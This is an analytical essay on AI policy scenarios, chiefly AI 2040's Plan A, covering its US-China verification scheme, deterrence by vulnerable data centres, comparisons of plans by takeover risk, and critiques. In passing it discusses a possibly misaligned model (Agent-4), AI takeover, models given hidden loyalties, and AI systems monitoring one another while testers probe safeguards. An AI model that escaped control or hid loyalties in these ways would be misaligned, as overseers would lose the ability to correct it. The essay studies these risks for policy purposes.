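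Real policies show the same sensitivity. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite short stories about AI's harms as if governments, companies or schools had taken various actions. For political manipulation alone, 31 possible actions gave more than two billion combinations. A search program looked for good combinations, scoring each on how much less harmful the rewritten stories seemed, how much the actions would cost, and how strongly members of the public supported them.

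When these three considerations had equal weight, the program selected only a few cheap and popular actions. It selected many more when reducing harm had the most weight. A government using the method would therefore have to decide how to weight the considerations before the program could identify the best policies by that standard. The scores came from a model trained to imitate ordinary people's ratings of how harmful a story seemed, so they cannot show that any policy would work. Barnett and colleagues offer the results as a starting point for discussion.

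Governments can ask the public about such values, but the scenarios they use may influence the answers. The British office commissioned a small study of how people responded to its first set, and participants put safety above making AI more capable. They also found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, perhaps partly because the office had deliberately left out any mostly favourable scenario. To give a more balanced picture, the 2026 set includes "Augmented Growth", in which living standards rise and most people keep their jobs.

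### Have any decisions changed?

The British office has the strongest claim to have influenced a government. In the foreword to the 2026 set, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that people across government have used the earlier stories to stress-test policies. She does not name a policy that changed as a result. The first set contributed to the AI Safety Summit, but the government had already decided to hold the summit.

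The other known effects are mostly on people who write about AI's future. The OECD's scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and CFG took the British set as support for its own choice of method. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a set for the G7 group of large economies, uses four futures, from "flat AI" to AGI, to argue that G7 countries should coordinate more on AI. This doesn't show that any country has done so because of the argument.

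None of these examples shows that the scenarios changed a government decision. Some may have, but this would be hard to establish because officials usually discuss unfinished policies in private, and a minister who changes her mind after a workshop may also have read the news, met a lobbyist or seen a new budget forecast.

Departments could collect better evidence with little extra work. Before a workshop, a team could write down which policy it prefers, what it would spend and why, then do the same a month later. If the team had funded the invented retraining scheme only from income tax before the workshop, then added a reserve and cited "Transformation Economy" in the minutes as the reason, that would be fair evidence that the scenario had an effect. Comparing these teams with others that received the scenarios later could show whether officials would have spotted the fault anyway. The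 British office already offers to help departments use its scenarios, so it could ask for these records when it does.

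## AI 2040, a scenario written as a recommendation

The British government's scenarios let officials test one policy against five futures, whereas the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tests a plan with a single story. Someone who favours the plan writes a detailed, plausible account of what happens after a government adopts it, and checks whether the world ends up better off. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the group calls this "scenario scrutiny" and expects many AI proposals to fail this test. In July 2026 it published its own plan in this form. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

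### Testing a liability law

One of the group's examples is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. If Congress passed such a law in 2026 and events then followed *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, its possibly misaligned model. Continuing to use the model could mean losing control of it, while shutting it down would give OpenBrain's Chinese rival the lead.

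The law may have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it hardly affects this choice. Agent-4 has not yet harmed any outsider who could sue, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to award damages.

A supporter of liability can reply that criminals are the main danger. If hackers use a model to attack a hospital, the courts will still be there to make the developer pay, so the developer has a reason to guard against misuse. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and accepts that a law may be meant to solve only part of the problem. It suggests that supporters of such a law write a story in which the law makes a difference, then ask how likely the story is and how much they had to contrive events for the law to matter.

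Scenario scrutiny can also test vaguer goals. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI, but that goal alone doesn't specify what to do after winning. The writer Gwern asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China a licence, or enjoy faster growth until Chinese systems came into use.

The group also tells writers to check that each government and company in the story does what best serves its interests. For instance, a country that signs a treaty may look for ways around it. One reader objected that real governments often act from ego or whim, so a story full of rational governments can mislead too.

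Passing the test does not prove that a policy is good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client should demand a blueprint, but should not award the contract just because the firm supplied one.

### Plan A year by year

Thomas Larsen, who had earlier founded an AI safety advocacy group, led the six-person team that wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). *AI 2040* calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the post announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that it shows what they think should happen, not what will. However, only the decision to adopt the plan is a recommendation, and the effects that follow in the story are predictions. A reader can therefore agree that the two governments should make a deal and still doubt that the economy would behave as the story describes.

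The table follows Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a business consultant's guide to the scenario.

| Year | Events in the story |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest election issue |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts; developers stop training new models; most countries join |
| 2030 | Research restarts in public, under limits on how capable AI may become |
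| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year |
| 2034 | The world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia) |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2038–2039 | Alignment becomes a science, and people begin to trust AI systems |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and work towards superintelligence resumes |

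In the scenario, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030 without the deal. When Larsen started the project, he thought there was about an even chance of this happening by then. China accepts the deal because it also fears unemployment and loss of control. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race and would therefore gain from an enforced tie.

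From 2030, researchers have to publish almost everything they learn about building AI, although customers can still use AI in private. A company can no longer build a lead on secret discoveries, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up. Outsiders can also examine how a company trains its models and may notice if somebody has given one a hidden loyalty. The commentary *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* raises the question of where AI research ends and ordinary mathematics, robotics or chip design begins. Companies could relabel secret work to escape a narrow definition of AI research, and inspectors would struggle to enforce a broad one.

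In AI 2040, the countries in the agreement let AI improve mainly through larger data centres instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. Capability rises to the level of the best human experts in 2035 and then stops. Until then, AI systems from different lineages monitor one another while testers try to defeat the safeguards. These methods are reaching their limits by then, so researchers use the pause to learn how to tell whether an AI can be trusted.

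In the scenario, AI and robots take over about 85 per cent of work by 2035. The economy is then growing by about 100 per cent a year, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology outlet. Companies must buy permits for computing power and robots, and the American government pays most of the proceeds to its citizens as a dividend. Each adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 prices. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The authors call this difference "a concession to political reality" and do not consider it fair.

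### How the two sides check each other

Plan A does not require the United States and China to trust each other. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In the first year, verification has four parts:

1. Chip makers and data-centre owners declare their large sales and purchases. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s.
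2. Analysts from many countries check the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.
3. Investigators look for missing chips. About 1 per cent of sales lead nowhere, mostly because of smugglers and discarded chips. Satellite images help to find half of these, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest.
4. Technicians fit data centres with devices that confirm they are running existing models and not training new ones.

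By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Alexander puts the untraced share of existing chips at 1.5 per cent. He reports the group's estimate that a country would need more than ten years to turn that much into a decisive advantage, which sets a deadline for the plan.

Technical progress sets another deadline, because verification would fail once a university's computers were powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the Plan A team's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would currently take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly link that many. The share needed would shrink if people owned many more devices or algorithms improved.

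### Data centres as hostages

The plan slows research but lets the stock of chips keep growing. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power in 2029, the total that year is about 280 million, and the 60 billion of 2034 is more than 200 times as much. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) cites a critic, Tom Davidson, who calls such a stockpile "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, governments could quickly use the chips to build superintelligence. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same ratio applied to increases, an intelligence explosion that took a year with the computing power of 2029 would take about ten days with 100 times as much.

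The plan relies mainly on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter either country from leaving the agreement and rushing to superintelligence. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to prevent this. The American data centres in Mongolia face the same threat from China. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence, but the targets are data centres instead of people.

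*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries that make their own decisions. It also warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to attack first, or to act rashly during a false alarm. Attacking first would not save the attacker's own data centres, because the other side would still have missiles to hit them. But a government that expected to lose its data centres within days might first use them to rush towards superintelligence, and with so much computing power, it might make real progress in that time. Larsen suggests studying a version of Plan A that limits computing power more and algorithms less. This would leave less computing power for such a rush and be easier to enforce, though it would presumably also leave less for economic growth.

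### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other ways the United States might respond. Lifland estimated the outcomes in the table, assuming the country attempts each plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coder to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
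|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified deal with China and open research | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation slows development, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading laboratory slows down by itself | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
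| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

All five consider Plan D the most likely, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10 per cent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55 per cent. The five think Plan B could provide more time than Plan C, but at a high risk of war.

An unlikely plan can still be worth recommending. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points. The gain would be different if a campaign for Plan A instead made some other plan more likely, which it might.

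Plan S is a worldwide halt to frontier development lasting at least a few years. AI 2040 says it might be better than Plan A and concedes that it is simpler and therefore harder for regulators to botch. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse "within a decade or so", after which the race would resume with less safety research done. But Plan A also has to last more than a decade, from 2029 to 2040. Alexander himself notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although the main American–Russian arms treaties survived for decades. The case for Plan A over Plan S therefore depends less on which agreement would last longer than on whether researchers need more capable AI systems to make progress on alignment.

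### Objections to the politics and the growth figures

A Semafor commentary compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Alexander concedes that the authors simply made the American government wise, but says they required every other country to behave believably. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his view that it is still good to recommend the right thing, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

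That is a fair answer to people who complain only that the plan is unlikely, but it does not address political events that the story leaves out. A reader of the launch post pointed out that the government never considers nationalising the AI companies, although it has the legal powers to do so and many voters dislike the companies. Nationalisation could remove many of the competing companies that the plan relies on.

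*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that *AI 2040* describes only half a deal, because it includes a lot about making computing power visible but no procedures for making decisions. In 2035, for example, American officials might think that AI had reached the level of top experts while Chinese officials disagreed. The two countries would need a way to decide whether the pause should begin.

The economic commentator James Pethokoukis objects to the growth figures. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) suggests that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis doubts that 50 per cent growth in one year is realistic and considers even 50 per cent over five years extraordinary for a rich country. The authors reply that they are unsure of the figures, which come from their own model, but confident that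 AI will transform the economy.

Pethokoukis's rule is too sweeping, since inspectors could count chips whether the economy was growing by 3 per cent or 50. The dividend, however, does depend on the growth figures. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $12 trillion, or two-fifths of American GDP in 2025. The payments of 2035 would cost about nine times American GDP in 2025. Slower growth would probably mean fewer lost jobs, so a much smaller dividend might be enough, but showing that would require a different scenario.

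Many critics doubt that superintelligence is near. If they are right, Plan A would impose inspections and delay useful technology for little benefit. A reader on Astral Codex Ten wanted AI 2040 to spend more time on a world in which AI self-improvement stalls or slows.

### Critics who dislike the good ending

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise its drafts, then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the scenario. His main complaint is selective optimism. He says AI 2040 mixes events the project wants with events included for realism, and readers cannot tell which is which. For example, by the scenario's 2040, people have handed so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it down if they wanted to. This might be the project's ideal, or the best outcome it thinks is politically possible.

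The consultant would prefer a much slower handover, because most people could not understand and agree to such a change within a year or two of experts starting to trust AI. He also doubts that anyone wants five centuries of scientific progress in five years, the pace of the story's supposed slowdown. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. They kept the dates and put one in the title, where readers can easily mistake a prediction for a target.

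In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one author defended the handover, arguing that the AI systems might by then be philosophically capable enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author conceded that making them that capable might be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

People would lose much of their bargaining power well before 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the share of Americans doing paid work by the mid-2030s at only 8 per cent, although Hamamoto puts employment at 17 per cent in 2038. On either figure, most people live on a dividend that a later government could cut, the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues warned about. Spreading AI across many companies and countries would make it harder for one ruler to control everything,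 but it would not guarantee the dividend.

### What writing a story exposed

Writing Plan A as a story exposed at least one serious weakness before publication. The authors wanted the two countries to pause before either had a superhuman coder. As they wrote this part, they realised that much of the technology for checking a pause did not yet exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their priorities for current policy. In a policy paper, they could have recommended a "verified pause" without asking when the verification technology would be ready.

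The detail also helped outsiders find faults. Critics could object to data centres in Mongolia because AI 2040 specified where they would go. The scenario was a much weaker test of American politics, since its authors had decided in advance that the United States would choose well, which left readers to raise the political problems afterwards.

The day after publication, Larsen listed work that the group had not finished:

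- **Rival scenarios:** nobody had written out the competing plans in similar depth. He wanted stories about Plan S, regulation that starts in the United States, treaties limiting chips, and a single international AI project.
- **Hidden projects:** the authors had differing intuitions about how far a secret project could get. They also did not know whether governments could tell early on if they were able to prevent the theft of AI models.
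- **Computing power:** the estimate that ten times less of it makes an intelligence explosion six times slower is uncertain, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times.
- **American government:** the group wanted better proposals for a regulator that industry could not capture, a subject outside its main expertise.

Without rival scenarios, it is hard to say whether Plan A is better than the alternatives. Critics have been able to look for faults in Plan A's 90 pages, but nobody has written a scenario about a treaty limiting chips, so many of that treaty's difficulties may still be hidden.

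A story this long may also fail to reach its intended readers. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought it too strange to persuade ordinary politicians, while another expected politicians' staff to read it. In September, the group added a one-page summary for policymakers.

### The plan and the events of 2026

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, and the next exchange was due by November. This supports the premise that both governments see a problem worth discussing. But in Plan A's first year, both governments also declare their chips, admit inspectors and stop training new models. The September announcement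 included none of these steps, and Trump said that week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. The nearest equivalent in *AI 2040* is the transparency law of 2027, which leaves the AI race largely unchanged.

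In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies went further, signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, an assessment of the argument behind the letter by the policy institute IFP, found evidence of rapid progress towards automated research. The resulting acceleration and risks were less well understood, according to the assessment, but it still supported some preparation.

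In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. *AI 2040* had said that the winner of the race was unlikely to slow down alone. The calls for coordination fit that view, since each company wanted its rivals to slow down too.

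The AI Futures Project also changed its advice in August, proposing that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement, which was close to what its paid critic had wanted. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of the interview with Kokotajlo that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading laboratories used about half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting this to around 10 per cent. Larsen estimates that a fivefold cut would make an intelligence explosion about three and a half times slower.

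The forecasts of November 2026 made Plan A's order of events look doubtful. They predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development, but the deal in the story comes in 2029. Alexander had estimated that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop, so even a crash programme started in December 2026 might finish too late. A limit on American companies could start sooner because it would not need China's consent or equipment that both governments trusted.

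## How scenarios influence what they describe

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2040* to make the future it describes more likely. A forecast can also change events when its author has no such aim, because people who believe it act differently. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and their main example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later changed to every two years. The American semiconductor industry came to use the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. A firm that made machines for printing circuits, for example, could work out how finely its next machine had to print and when chip makers would want it. If the machine was late, they would buy from another firm. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

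The prophecy was self-fulfilling only because engineers were able to keep up with it. If the roadmaps had set a target of doubling every month, firms would have missed it however firmly they believed in it. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive early can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI closer, but it cannot make an unworkable method work.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a health ministry warns of a severe flu season and more people get vaccinated, the season may turn out mild. A forecast of an AI race could make the race more or less likely. Suppose a respected group publishes the chance that the United States and China will race to superintelligence, and officials ignore a figure of 20 per cent but act on one of 80 per cent. The higher figure could help cause a race if countries race mainly because they fear each other, or help prevent one if they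 would drift into a race unless somebody stopped them.

| Published chance of a race | Actual chance if alarmed officials speed up | Actual chance if alarmed officials negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the middle column, both forecasts are accurate, so the group's choice of which one to publish partly decides what will happen. In the last column, neither is accurate, so switching to the other figure doesn't help. Track records are therefore hard to interpret, because a warning will look like a bad forecast if it leads to a treaty and a good one if it starts a race.

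*AI 2027* could give officials a reason to hurry or to negotiate, depending on whether they remember that the Chinese company is two months behind or that the race ends with the death of almost everyone. A speaker in *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, accuses *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* of helping to "hyperstition the race", meaning to bring it about by describing it. The accusation fits *Situational Awareness* better, since Aschenbrenner argued openly for an American lead. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the United States and China adopt what Lawfare calls "tremendous transparency" to prevent a race. Officials will probably find that story persuasive only if they already think the other side might keep its word.

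### Who read AI 2027, and what changed

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Vance mentioned it to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Six days earlier, Douthat had published his conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). In the passage that Faster, Please! reproduces, Vance imagines a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe. He says "I'm worried about this stuff" and that he has read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

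Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. One online commenter concluded that *AI 2027* had failed, because its most powerful reader still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Another replied that getting a vice-president to treat a pause as even conceivable was a remarkable success for any piece of writing.

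Neither commenter could compare Vance's answer with the one he would have given without reading the story, but his earlier and later statements help a little. National Catholic Register's *Vance Takes to ‘Catholic Twitter’ to Defend Position on AI Deregulations* (2025) shows him arguing for lighter regulation before *AI 2027* appeared. In May 2026, a year after the interview, he said at the White House that Trump "wants us to be pro-innovation" (The Catholic Herald, 2026). In September he complained of "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. So he has voiced worries about AI for more than a year while defending much the same policy as before. The story may have made him more cautious in private, but his public statements don't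 show it.

It is hard to find any law, budget or company decision that cites *AI 2027* as a reason. Kokotajlo's invitation to a Senate subcommittee shows that legislators wanted to hear from him, but not that they changed a bill. The evidence that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced funding may be stronger. Elon Musk recommended the book a few months before he donated to safety research, although he might have given the money anyway.

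The idea of AGI has had a clearer effect on business than any single story about it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Scenario writers had imagined AGI as a turning point in history, and this test made it a commercial benchmark. The term also lost much of its meaning, since a very profitable chatbot might pass the test while a superhuman system that nobody had yet sold would fail it.

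### The ideas behind the pursuit of AGI

Some critics think stories about AGI have far more influence than citations reveal, because they shape what people consider worth building. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many researchers had come to treat AGI as the main goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their answer. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds.

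Gebru and Torres trace the values of these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

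Their evidence is mainly historical. They trace ideas from one movement to the next and record the people and organisations connected with each. Globaia, which turned their list into a data set, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Such connections can show where an ambition came from and who paid for it. They are weaker evidence about what a particular engineer believes, and they cannot show whether AGI is possible or dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists can use without sharing his views.

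The history of eugenics matters when a scenario depends on a judgement about which people or lives are better. A writer who describes a world of enhanced, highly intelligent people as an obvious improvement has made such a judgement, perhaps without noticing. A disabled reader might ask who decided which traits to remove, and someone who knows that history is more likely to see that the question needs an answer.

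Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can work out how to make such systems safe. Their argument does not depend on the history. Drexler reached much the same recommendation by thinking about the dangers of a superintelligent agent.

### Vague promises and large investments

Belsunces Gonçalves asks how the idea of AGI keeps attracting money when nobody has agreed on what it is. Ordinary hype soon fades because customers find out whether the promised product works. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so investors can't easily tell whether the promise has failed.

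*Deep Hype* divides uncertainty about AGI into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it is worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Companies can benefit from each kind. Because AGI has no agreed definition, an investor who wants cheaper office work and one who hopes for a cure for cancer can support the same project. If no date was fixed for its arrival, a delay doesn't count as a failure. And if AGI might kill everyone, its developers can present themselves as humanity's guardians and ask for a large say in the rules.

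The evidence consists of statements by industry leaders and investment figures. In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days is about five and a half years and five thousand is nearly fourteen, so his prediction could not be shown wrong before 2030. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which *Deep Hype* describes as the largest funding round ever by a private technology start-up. Extravagant promises about AI date back decades. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 of reading every day that computers would "soon be able to take over our jobs".

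These quotations show that AI leaders make vague and changing promises, but not that the vagueness brought in the money, since OpenAI's sales were also growing quickly. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and researchers could test the theory by comparing how much similar companies raised after making vague promises and after making precise ones. The paper also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman testified to the Senate, when the letter came out nearly eight weeks before his testimony.

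A more serious weakness is that almost anything people say about AGI would fit the theory. In its terms, hope and fear both sustain excitement, predictions that AGI is near create urgency, predictions that it is distant postpone disappointment, and company leaders can gain influence by supporting or opposing regulation. The charge that nobody can check the promises also fits some scenarios much better than others. *AI 2027*, for example, made numerical predictions for 2025 that its authors have since graded.

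Some scenario writers have also lost or risked losing money by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of what his family owned. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now want an industry-wide pause, which would be expensive for every leading AI company. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, started an investment fund based on his expectations about AI.

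Giving up money is good evidence that a forecaster is sincere, but neither sincerity nor self-interest determines whether a forecast is right. Motives matter more when readers can't check a claim. If a forecaster says that a company's revenue quadrupled last year, readers can look up the accounts. If he says that the last step to superintelligence would take people nearly a century without AI's help, they have only his judgement to go on, so it is reasonable to ask about his interests and those of the people around him. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about whole communities, arguing that forecasters and AI laboratories may all make the same mistake because they share friends and incentives.

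### Fatalism in three camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps that rarely agree: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a defence of rapid progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a statement of principles from Gebru's institute, DAIR. It applies the same questions to each text, including what future the text describes, who wins and loses, and how much people can still change.

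| Text | What happens on the present course | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Governments agree on a worldwide "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Fear and regulation lead to stagnation | Entrepreneurs build faster in free markets |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | AI deepens existing inequality | The communities affected take the lead in research |

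Oldenburg and Papyshev found a kind of fatalism in all three texts. Each presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt its remedy, which leaves little room for partial or experimental measures. The finding about DAIR is the most unexpected, because critics of AI's present harms often accuse others of treating technology as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev think these critics can make injustice seem just as inevitable, and that some regard reform as futile.

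"Fatalism" is too strong a word for much of this writing. A warning can be meant to prevent the outcome it describes, as when a doctor says that a patient will die without antibiotics. The criticism applies better to claims that only one response can work. MIRI's choice between a worldwide halt and extinction, for example, leaves out measures that might reduce the danger without removing it. Many longer scenarios do better on this point. *AI 2027* has two endings that diverge at a single committee decision, and *AI 2040* compares its plan with several others.

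Three documents are also a small sample for describing three movements, and a manifesto is usually more dramatic than its supporters' other writing. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, used the amount of computing power behind a model to trigger regulation, which treats larger models as more dangerous. But officials may have chosen computing power simply because they could measure it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

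They would prefer governments to run small trials, record the harm that AI does, and revise the rules as evidence comes in. Their examples include American nuclear regulators, who tightened safety requirements after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge the objection that people might not survive the first AI disaster of the kind MIRI fears, and they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. They would still use worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate.

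### Who takes part in writing

Gebru, Torres and Belsunces Gonçalves object that a small group of people is deciding what everyone's future should look like. Computer scientists have tried to involve others, and Barnett and colleagues examined how often this has happened and to what extent. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, for research published between January 2015 and January 2025. They found 555 records and rejected 436 after reading the abstracts, often because "scenario" meant something else, such as a set of traffic conditions for testing a self-driving car. They read the other 119 papers in full and kept 59.

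Of these papers, 22 used scenarios mainly to learn what people needed or valued, and 12 to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures. Ten tried to provoke ethical reflection, ten looked for threats, and five explored how people would react to new inventions. The number of papers using the method rose from an average of two a year up to 2020 to 15 in 2024.

The review also sorts the papers by how much power the participants had:

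| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the researchers write and judge the scenarios themselves | 3 |
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment on what the researchers offer | 21 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers drew up | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the work and have authority over the outcome | 5 |

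The table overstates public involvement, because some participants were professionals, such as AI researchers. People without relevant expertise wrote the scenarios alone in 20 per cent of the papers and with experts in another 27 per cent. In another 17 per cent, they only judged what experts had written. At the "consult" level, experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers. The review leaves out law, social science and futures research published elsewhere, so the proportions may differ in those fields.

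In one of the five projects that participants owned, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities in groups and discussed what green energy could do for them. Other researchers made storyboards for people who could not read and recorded scenarios for blind participants. These projects mostly concerned technologies that people might soon use at home or at work. Doing the same for superintelligence would be harder because nobody has experienced it. But people don't need to understand how a model works to say what they would do if they lost their job to one, or whether they would trust a government that paid them a dividend.

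Wider authorship would probably do little for the technical side of a scenario. A nurse is no better placed than an AI researcher to estimate how fast algorithms will improve, but she may know much better whether a hospital would let an AI system prescribe drugs, what the staff would do if it made a fatal mistake, and how long they would keep checking its work. Scenario writers have to answer all of these questions, and often do so in a single sentence.

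Other authors might also notice people whom the usual stories overlook. A Mongolian writing *AI 2040* might start by asking whether parliament would accept American data centres that China must be able to destroy, what it would demand in return, and who would protect the people living nearby. Any of these issues could delay or stop the agreement, so the answers matter to Americans and Chinese too.

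Inviting more people to write scenarios does not guarantee a fair selection, because people with free time and strong opinions are the most likely to volunteer. An organiser who writes the opening can also steer the rest of the story. Researchers could test how much authorship matters by giving the same technical assumptions to several groups, such as soldiers, nurses, AI engineers and Mongolian officials, and asking each to write what happens next. If all the groups placed the important decisions at the same points, the narrow authorship of existing scenarios would be less of a problem than its critics suppose.
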